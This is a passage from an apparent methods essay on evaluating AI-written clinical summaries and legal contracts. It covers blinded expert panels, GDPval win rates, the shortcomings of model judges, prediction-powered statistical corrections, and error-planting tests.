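The totals are equal because the AI summaries gained in conciseness what they lost in completeness. But brevity does not make up for a missing treatment plan when another doctor takes over a patient's care. At least one reviewer distrusted 43 of the AI summaries and 13 of the doctors'. Some of this was individual taste, since the two reviewers never distrusted the same doctor's summary. More worryingly, both distrusted nine of the AI summaries. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients that week, so at the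 same rate, unedited AI summaries for all of them would have included about 33 that two clinicians would distrust.

A presence checklist would have picked up some of these problems. Mehri and colleagues examined 20 AI summaries with very low completeness scores and found that ten lacked the clinical course, nine the management plan and five the diagnosis. A checklist with those items would probably also have ranked the doctors' summaries higher overall, which is closer to the reviewers' judgement on trust than the experts' own total score was.

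But even if reviewers distrusted all 20 of those summaries, one or both reviewers objected to at least 23 others for some other reason. A summary that named only one of a patient's three treatments would pass the checklist item for "treatment", whereas the clinicians were judging whether it included every relevant event and decision. The checklist would also have had no items for correctness or conciseness. The doctors' summaries averaged 204 words and the AI's averaged 124, so counting items would have rewarded the extra length wherever it added an item and never penalised it for being tedious.

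The high marks for correctness deserve less weight than the other results, because the reviewers did not have the patients' full records. They could notice contradictions between the two summaries, but they could not have known if the AI had invented a normal scan result that the doctor's summary did not mention. The paper reports that the reviewers identified no invented information, but this is weaker evidence than if they had checked the records.

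The blinding may also have been imperfect. The AI summaries were much more uniform in length than the doctors', and in earlier work by the same group, clinicians recognised most AI summaries. Some of the distrust could therefore come from reviewers guessing which summaries were AI-written. The comparison also leaves out six cases in which the software failed to generate a summary, a failure that a hospital would notice in use. The software normally requires doctors to review and edit the drafts, so the results describe the unedited drafts, not what would reach a patient's file.

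### The same model family with a longer letter

The earlier study by Tung and colleagues produced nearly the opposite pattern of results. They wrote records for five fictional urology patients, and GPT-4 and two junior doctors each wrote a discharge letter to each patient's family doctor. Five senior primary care physicians, with an average of 34 years in practice, graded all 15 letters without knowing that any came from a language model.

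Here the AI letters were longer, averaging 276 words against 155. They scored higher for information (4.32 against 3.70) and slightly lower for conciseness (3.60 against 3.64). Overall satisfaction was 3.96 for GPT-4 and 3.62 for the junior doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 also gave follow-up advice on a pancreatic lesion found by accident on a scan, while the junior doctors mentioned the lesion without such advice.

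How much the developers tell the model to write may thus affect whether AI or human letters are rated more complete. Both studies used OpenAI models from the older GPT-4 generation, so they are more useful as examples of method than as a guide to current tools.

The 2024 study also shows the value of choosing a primary outcome. It compared the letters on six qualities and a total score, and only the difference in information was statistically significant (p = 0.03). If there were no real differences and the seven tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). The qualities overlap, so the true chance is somewhat lower, but the result is still weaker evidence than it would be if the study had set out to test information alone. The other results do not justify the paper's conclusion that the letters were of equivalent quality, because a study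 with five patients and five graders could easily miss a sizeable difference.

Two members of the research team, not the blinded panel, checked the letters for invented facts and found none. This was sensible because they could compare each letter with the record, but checkers from outside the team would have been more convincing.

### From 13.7% to 70.9% in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and accounting. According to Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, the professionals who helped develop the tasks averaged 14 years' experience. The blinded expert comparisons cover the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public. Graders from the relevant occupation see the request, the reference files and unlabelled pieces of work, then rank the pieces and give written reasons. The pieces are finished products such as reports and spreadsheets,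 so the test is much closer to document drafting than an exam is.

The main result is the share of comparisons in which graders rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives 13.7% for GPT-4o. AIgazine reports 38.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025. A finding from early 2025 that professionals do better work than AI may therefore be badly out of date.

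These figures include ties, which makes them easy to misread. If graders called 30% of the GPT-5.2 Thinking comparisons ties, the model would have won 40.9% and lost 29.1%. The professionals' own share of wins and ties would be 59.1%, also more than half, so the model would be ahead by less than "70.9%" suggests. The rate also counts a loss due to dull formatting the same as a loss due to a ruinous tax error.

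OpenAI also trained a model to imitate the graders. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *GDPval* describes this as a gap of only five points, but if random guessing would produce 50% agreement, the experts were 21 points above chance and the automated grader was 16, about three-quarters as much.

Some of the more recent scores on these tasks do not come from experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used blinded model judges to compare AI work with an expert's reference version. In a check of three small models, pairs of judges agreed 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. Artificial Analysis's leaderboard ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026, with a rating of 1890. Such a rating is useful for ranking models, but comparing it with the 70.9% would not show whether AI has pulled further ahead of professionals.

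Replacing expert graders with a model can matter a great deal in law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared marks from an official Polish examining committee with marks from GPT-4o on AI-written answers to a legal exam. Their marks for style were broadly similar, but GPT-4o missed many of the weaknesses in law and logic that the committee had pointed out, gave higher marks throughout, and hardly distinguished much better answers from much worse ones. Comparing only the style marks would not have revealed these problems. A newer model would probably do better.

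### When law professors prefer the AI

Some of the most favourable evidence for AI in law comes from short answers to students' questions. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors who taught contract law from the same textbook. The professors answered 40 questions of the kind students ask after class, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that had access to the textbook. The professors then made 2,918 blinded choices between pairs of answers, never judging their own, and each time picked the one they would rather give to a student.

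The 16 professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's in 75.3% of comparisons, and each of them preferred the AI more often than not. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

To limit the effect of length, the researchers told the models to write about as much as the professors had in sample answers. They also tested whether features such as length, structure and a confident tone could explain the result. Longer answers tended to win, but the AI won more often than these features predicted, so the professors were probably responding to content as well.

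The professors were told to spend no more than about three minutes on an answer and to do no research. Those limits are realistic for a question after class, but the results do not show how a professor's answer would compare after an afternoon of research, let alone how a lawyer's contract would.

The study did not measure correctness either. On many of the questions, two opposing answers could both be good, and the professors had to choose one even if they thought the two were equally good or equally wrong. The professors agreed on which answer was better about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% on hypothetical cases. The researchers argue that this agreement reflects a shared professional standard. But two professors who each chose Gemini 76% of the time would agree 63% of the time by chance, so the evidence for a shared standard is stronger for policy questions than for hypothetical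 cases.

The result also depends heavily on which people the AI is compared with. The strongest professor won 51% of contests against the AI and the weakest won 3%, so a study with only one of them could have reported an AI win rate anywhere from 49% to 97%. *Judge AI* (2026) similarly criticizes many studies in legal research for comparing models with research assistants or students without making clear how those people's work compares with an experienced professional's.

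### Lawyers against drafting tools

LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that a 2025 benchmark by LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers on 30 contract-drafting tasks. The lawyers had an average of ten years' experience. A draft counted as reliable if it followed the instructions, got the facts right and was legally adequate. The lawyers' drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer reached 70%, and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%.

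The best tool produced reliable drafts on 22 of the 30 tasks, and the best lawyer on 21. The 95% confidence interval for the tool's rate is about 56% to 86%. The study assessed 450 drafts, or 15 per task. If each of the 13 tools produced one draft per task, two of the 15 were written by lawyers, and the lawyers' 56.7% is based on about 60 drafts.

Experts did not grade most of this work blind. HumanSignal's *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*, written by the company whose software ran the scoring, explains that two model judges assessed every draft. Legal experts ruled on the drafts where the judges disagreed and did spot checks. This saves a lot of expert time, but if both judges accept the same unlawful clause, a lawyer will see it only if a spot check happens to include it. The experts also read both judges' reasoning before deciding, which could have influenced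 them. It would be safer for experts to record a verdict before reading that reasoning.

Blinded comparisons usually test a tool's unaided draft, but most lawyers would edit it. To find out what the tool adds, researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without it and have experts grade the results. Harasta and colleagues cite a trial by Choi and others (2024) as the first of this kind for legal work. In that trial, AI assistance made people consistently and substantially faster, but it improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. The benefit may also depend on the user. *Judge AI* cites research in which GPT significantly improved the exam performance of weaker law students, so a trial that recruits only beginners could overstate what experienced lawyers would gain.

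### How far experts can be trusted

Experts who disagree can still reach a reliable verdict together if their mistakes are independent. Suppose one document in each pair is truly better and every expert has the same probability p of choosing it. Two experts then agree with probability:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two experts agree 71% of the time, as in *GDPval*, a single expert would choose the right document about 82% of the time. The majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, and the majority of five about 96%.

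This no longer holds if the experts share a bias, and document length is an obvious possible source of one. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work for 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers either scored the documents with detailed rubrics written by legal experts or chose the better of two documents.

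| | Choosing the better of two | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Intended better document came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

On this evidence, simple comparison is both quicker and more accurate than an expert-written rubric. But the documents of higher intended quality were also usually longer. The researchers had lawyers judge 300 more pairs after reversing which document was longer, and estimated that about two-thirds of the advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, accuracy would fall from 66.9% to roughly 56%. Yang and colleagues note that some of the preference for longer documents may be legitimate, because careful legal analysis often takes more words. A lawyer who compares two documents in under two minutes may also be using length as a shortcut, especially when checking every authority would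 take an hour.

The researchers set the quality levels through their prompts, so the rubrics may have been measuring something else that mattered. About three-quarters of comparisons on individual rubric items were ties, which suggests that many items could not distinguish good documents from better ones. A rubric does at least record why a document lost marks, whereas a developer cannot tell what to fix from a preference unless the lawyer also writes down a reason.

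A panel's verdict can also depend on who agrees to take part. Salinas and colleagues invited 60 professors, and 16 completed the study. Professors from the most highly ranked law schools made up 22% of those invited but 38% of the participants. Thousands of judgements from such a panel can show quite precisely what its members prefer, but not whether other professors would agree.

A missing source document is a more serious problem than a small panel, because even a large panel can't detect a plausible invented fact without the source to check it against. For clinical notes and contracts, it makes sense to have one person with the full file check each factual statement while blinded experts judge whether the document is sound and usable. The checker doesn't need to know who wrote the document either.

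### Checklists can be too harsh or too kind

Blinded experts have rated AI work above professionals' work in some studies and trusted it less in others, so a checklist that disagrees with them may be scoring AI work too high or too low. The contract-drafting benchmark has examples of both errors.

One task required a penalty of 10%. Every AI tool got the figure right, but one lawyer wrote 9%. A checklist item for the presence of a penalty clause would have given them all the same mark. In another task, the penalty clause was potentially unenforceable under New York law. AI tools warned about this. The lawyers did not mention it in their drafts, though they might have raised it with a client in conversation. A presence checklist would normally have no item for such a warning, so the tools would have received no credit for what may have been the most valuable part of their answer.

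A third task required the drafter to combine a template, a term sheet and emails, and to take a company's details from a screenshot. Only a human lawyer extracted all of the details. The AI drafts all contained company details, but some were incomplete and some were wrong. Every one of these drafts could still have passed a checklist item that covered only whether the contract identified the parties.

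## Using a few expert grades to correct many checklist scores

Researchers who cannot afford to have experts grade every draft can have them grade a random sample. The average gap between the experts' grades and the checklist scores in that sample estimates the gap across all the drafts, and the researchers can correct the overall checklist score by that amount. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) generalized this idea into a method for combining a few trustworthy measurements with many automated predictions. In one test, they combined satellite-based predictions of forest cover in the Amazon with labels collected largely through field visits. They needed 21 labelled parcels of land to establish that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 without the predictions. For simple averages, the method is the same as the difference estimator, which survey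 statisticians already used.

### From 92% to 72%

The correction needs one expert verdict and one checklist verdict on every graded document. Here the expert's verdict is 1 if they would accept the draft and 0 if they would reject it. The checklist's verdict is 1 if every item is present and 0 if not.

corrected rate = checklist pass rate on all documents + average of (expert verdict − checklist verdict) in the graded sample

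Suppose a tool writes 400 contracts and 92% of them pass the checklist. Lawyers then grade a random 50:

| | Lawyers accept | Lawyers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the checklist | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Fails the checklist | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The difference is −1 for the ten contracts that passed the checklist but not the lawyers, and 0 for the other 40. The average is −0.20, so the corrected acceptance rate is 92% − 20%, or 72%. The lawyers' grades alone give 70%. The corrected figure is slightly higher because 90% of the sample passed the checklist but 92% of all the contracts did, which suggests the sample was slightly worse than the whole set.

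The standard error has one part for the graded sample and one for the full set:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / number graded + variance of the checklist verdicts / number of documents)

In the example, this is √(0.16/50 + 0.0736/400), or about 5.8 percentage points. The standard error from the lawyers' grades alone is √(0.21/50), or about 6.5 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore narrows from 57–83% to 61–83%. (The formula treats the 50 and the 400 as separate sets. Allowing for the overlap changes the standard error by less than 0.1 points.)

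### Why the checklist adds so little precision

Without the checklist, the lawyers would have needed to grade about 62 contracts instead of 50 to get the same precision, so the 400 checklist scores were equivalent to about 12 more expert grades. The checklist passed ten of the 15 contracts that the lawyers rejected, so a pass does not help much in predicting their verdict. If every contract passed, the checklist would add no precision. Scoring 40,000 contracts instead of 400 would reduce the standard error only from 5.8 to 5.7 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 that the lawyers graded.

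A checklist that tracked the lawyers' judgement more closely would help much more. Suppose it failed 13 of the 15 unacceptable contracts and only one of the 35 acceptable ones, and 74% of the full set passed. The corrected rate would again be 72%, but the standard error would be about 4.1 points. Matching that precision without the checklist would take about 125 expert grades.

*PPI++* (2023) refines the method by giving the checklist a weight, λ, that depends on how well it predicts the experts' verdicts:

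corrected rate = expert acceptance rate in the sample + λ × (checklist pass rate on all documents − checklist pass rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the checklist. The best weight in the example is about 0.78, which gives a rate of 71.6% and a standard error of 5.7 points.

Researchers can estimate the benefit before paying for any grades. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends this formula for the effective sample size, which is the number of expert grades that would give the same precision on their own:

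effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of graded documents, N is the total number, and ρ is the correlation between the checklist scores and the expert grades. In the example, ρ² is about 0.26, so combining 50 grades with the checklist scores gives an estimate about as precise as 65 grades would alone. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2. The checklist in the example falls between these thresholds.

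*PPI++* describes the weighted version as "essentially never worse" than using the expert grades alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this can fail when there are few grades, because researchers must estimate the weight from the same small sample. For normally distributed scores, the method helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 with 50 grades and 0.28 with 15. The checklist's correlation of 0.51 is well above both, but the threshold is only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts, and the 0.51 estimate depends on just five failing contracts. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same grades to set the weight and calculate the result tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert grades for each system or condition, and the accompanying software reports no corrected results with fewer than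 15.

### Why the sample must be random

The correction assumes that the average gap between expert and checklist scores is the same in the drafts that experts graded as in the rest. If those drafts are chosen at random, the two averages differ only by chance, and the standard error accounts for this.

The correction would probably fail if the lawyers tried to save time by reviewing only the contracts that the checklist flags. In the example, 32 of the 400 contracts fail the checklist. The lawyers rejected every failing contract in the random sample, so they would probably reject nearly all 32. The average difference between their grades and the checklist's would then be close to zero, and the "corrected" rate would stay at about 92%. Nobody would have read the 368 contracts that passed, about 80 of which are probably unacceptable.

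Less obvious kinds of selection cause the same problem. Lawyers might grade the shortest contracts first and run out of time, or a firm might send them only the drafts that users complained about. A manual review like the one Narayanan and Singh planned for about 10% of their generated clauses could support a correction, but only if the reviewed clauses are a random sample and the researchers publish the grades.

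Researchers can still examine more of the risky drafts if they select at random within each group and then weight each group by its share of all drafts. Suppose the lawyers grade 40 contracts that passed the checklist and ten that failed, and accept 31 of the 40 and none of the ten. The raw acceptance rate is 62%, which is too low because failing contracts are overrepresented in the sample. If 92% of all contracts passed the checklist and 8% failed, the weighted rate is 0.92 × 77.5% + 0.08 × 0%, or 71.3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to samples with known weights like these.

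The checklist also has to be final before the experts start grading. If a developer rewrites items after seeing where the lawyers disagreed with the checklist, it will match the lawyers' judgment better on those 50 contracts than on the other 350, so the correction will be too small. Arawjo advises tuning a model judge on a separate set of documents for this reason, and counts even informal changes to the judge's prompt as tuning.

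The correction treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, but experts often disagree, and choosing drafts at random for them to grade does not correct their errors. A study should therefore state how many people graded each draft and how it settled differences.

### When the drafting tool changes

Suppose the developer adds the checklist to the tool's prompt, and 98% of new contracts pass. Subtracting the old gap of 20 points gives an estimated acceptance rate of 78%, six points higher than before. But if the tool now includes the clauses it used to omit and writes them badly, lawyers may still accept only 72%. The gap would then have grown to 26 points, and the developer could not detect the change from the old grades.

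Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that can cope with some changes. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of acceptable documents it passes) and specificity (the share of unacceptable documents it fails):

corrected rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction remains unbiased if the proportion of good documents changes, provided that the judge still makes each kind of mistake at the same rate. It could suit, for example, a batch of harder briefs that leads to more bad contracts of the same kinds. In a simulation of such changes, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that the correction was off by less than 0.7 percentage points on average, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14.

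This correction makes the estimate less precise. In the 50 graded contracts, the checklist's sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is only 33%, so the formula gives (0.92 + 0.33 − 1) / 0.33, or about 76%. The estimate's standard error is about 9.7 points, compared with 6.5 from the lawyers' grades alone, because dividing by 0.33 triples any error in the numerator. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, the original prediction-powered correction is more precise than this one when the graded documents are a random sample.

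A new drafting tool may also change the judge's error rates, in which case reusing the old correction can be worse than not correcting at all. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on test questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one model judge's raw scores placed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at spotting Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, so the same error rates could not be right for both.

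Correcting each model's scores separately gave the right winner but too large a lead, 14.9 points. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, researchers should doubt every estimate. For a drafting tool, the safest policy is to buy some new expert grades after each substantial change to the model or prompt.

### What corrections have achieved with model judges

Raw scores from a model judge can be misleading even when the judge is fairly good. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If experts would accept 50% of one tool's documents and 95% of another's, this judge would pass 60% and 87%, so the gap would shrink from 45 points to 27. In a test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, raw judge scores were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero.

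The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups of equal quality, in which a statistical test should find a false difference 5% of the time. When the judge gave ratings on a scale, false positives were most common at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". With yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time. This is probably because a single judge's bias does not cancel out, so with a thousand scores even a small bias can look like a significant difference between tools. Tests corrected with random samples of human grades kept false positives close to 5%.

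The savings in expert time are smaller than the bias reductions. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for their correction to give more precise results than the same number of human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) argue that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, whatever correction researchers use. The savings in their experiments were smaller still.

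That limit may not apply when the person marking the checklist has the statute and the client's instructions, because they may spot faults that the drafting tool cannot. But a model judge that misses the same faults as the drafting tool will barely reduce the number of expert grades needed.

Experts may also grade smaller units than the ones the study reports on. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to search engines, where people label individual results but the score is for the whole query. A drafting study has a similar mismatch if lawyers grade clauses but the reported score is for whole contracts.

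### Planting known errors

A cheaper check is to plant known errors and measure how many are caught. Ali and colleagues propose this for human reviewers, but it also works for checklists and model judges. An expert first confirms that the original documents are sound, then writes or approves the errors. In a data-processing contract, the expert might delete the audit clause, let the processor appoint subcontractors without authorisation, name the wrong company as controller, or add a schedule that contradicts the confidentiality clause. A checklist that tests only whether clauses are present would catch only the deletion. With ten errors of each type, its overall catch rate would be 25%. Reporting the rate for each type would be more useful, because it would show that the checklist catches all the deletions and none of the other errors.

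*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could find 180 errors planted in 60 academic papers. The errors included typing errors, reversed meanings and absurd insertions. The model found 50% when it read one paper at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large ones. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance. In large batches, the model also reported errors that were in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel". Counting only how many errors it reported would not have revealed this failure. An evaluator should therefore check each reported error against the list of planted ones, and run the test with the same batch size as the real evaluation.

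The planted errors need checking too. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used a language model to write errors to insert into research papers. The researchers examined 40 of them and judged that 33 were real errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. A reviewer who correctly ignored the two that were not errors would have lost marks.

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch helps in estimating how many real errors they missed. If reviewers catch 30% of planted unlawful clauses and find three real ones in 100 contracts, the true number is probably nearer ten. This assumes that real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, which may be wrong if the planted clauses are crude or differ in style from the surrounding text. The catch rate is also imprecise when few errors are planted. If reviewers catch ten of 20, the 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 70%.

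### No critical errors in 50 documents

If the experts find no critical errors in 50 randomly chosen documents, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. When a fraction p of all documents contains a critical error, the chance of finding none in n random documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 documents, this chance falls to 5% when p is 5.8%.

A shortcut for calculating the limit is to divide three by the number of documents. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. John D. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) applies it to proofreading, where finding no typos in 20 pages is compatible with errors on up to 15% of pages. Guidance from the University of York uses a stricter 2.5% cut-off, which would raise the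 limit for 50 documents to about 7%.

Even if a test of 50 contracts finds no critical errors, a firm that produces 1,000 contracts a year could still have as many as 60 with critical errors. Lowering that upper limit from 6% to 1% would require testing about 300 contracts and finding no critical errors.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every critical error. If they catch 70% of planted errors in tests, the limit for 50 contracts rises from 6% to about 8.6% (6% divided by 0.7). If they could not recognise critical errors, as with a scorer who checks only whether items are present, finding no errors would put no limit on the rate.

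### How strong a claim each kind of evidence allows

When a judge's error rates look unreliable, Fiedler advises researchers to "weaken the claim" instead of picking the correction that gives the best result. The same advice applies to any study whose evidence is narrower than its intended conclusion. The table uses invented figures to show the strongest claim that each kind of evidence would support. Each claim applies only to the version of the tool tested and to similar briefs.

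| Evidence | Strongest sentence a study may write |
|---|---|
| Presence checklist only | "Of the 400 drafts, 92% contained every item on our list." |
| Expert-written criteria, checked for presence by non-experts or a model | "Of the 400 drafts, 92% contained every item that our panel of lawyers considered essential." |
| Timed users, randomly assigned to work with or without the tool | "Lawyers using the tool took an average of 65 minutes to finish a contract, including checking and correction, compared with 90 minutes without it." |
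| Checklist scores corrected with a random expert-graded subset | "We estimate that lawyers would accept 72% of the drafts (95% confidence interval 61% to 83%). They found no critical errors in 50 drafts, so the rate could still be as high as about 6%." |
| Full blinded panel | "Lawyers who did not know who had written the contracts accepted 72% of the tool's and 80% of those by experienced lawyers working from the same instructions." |
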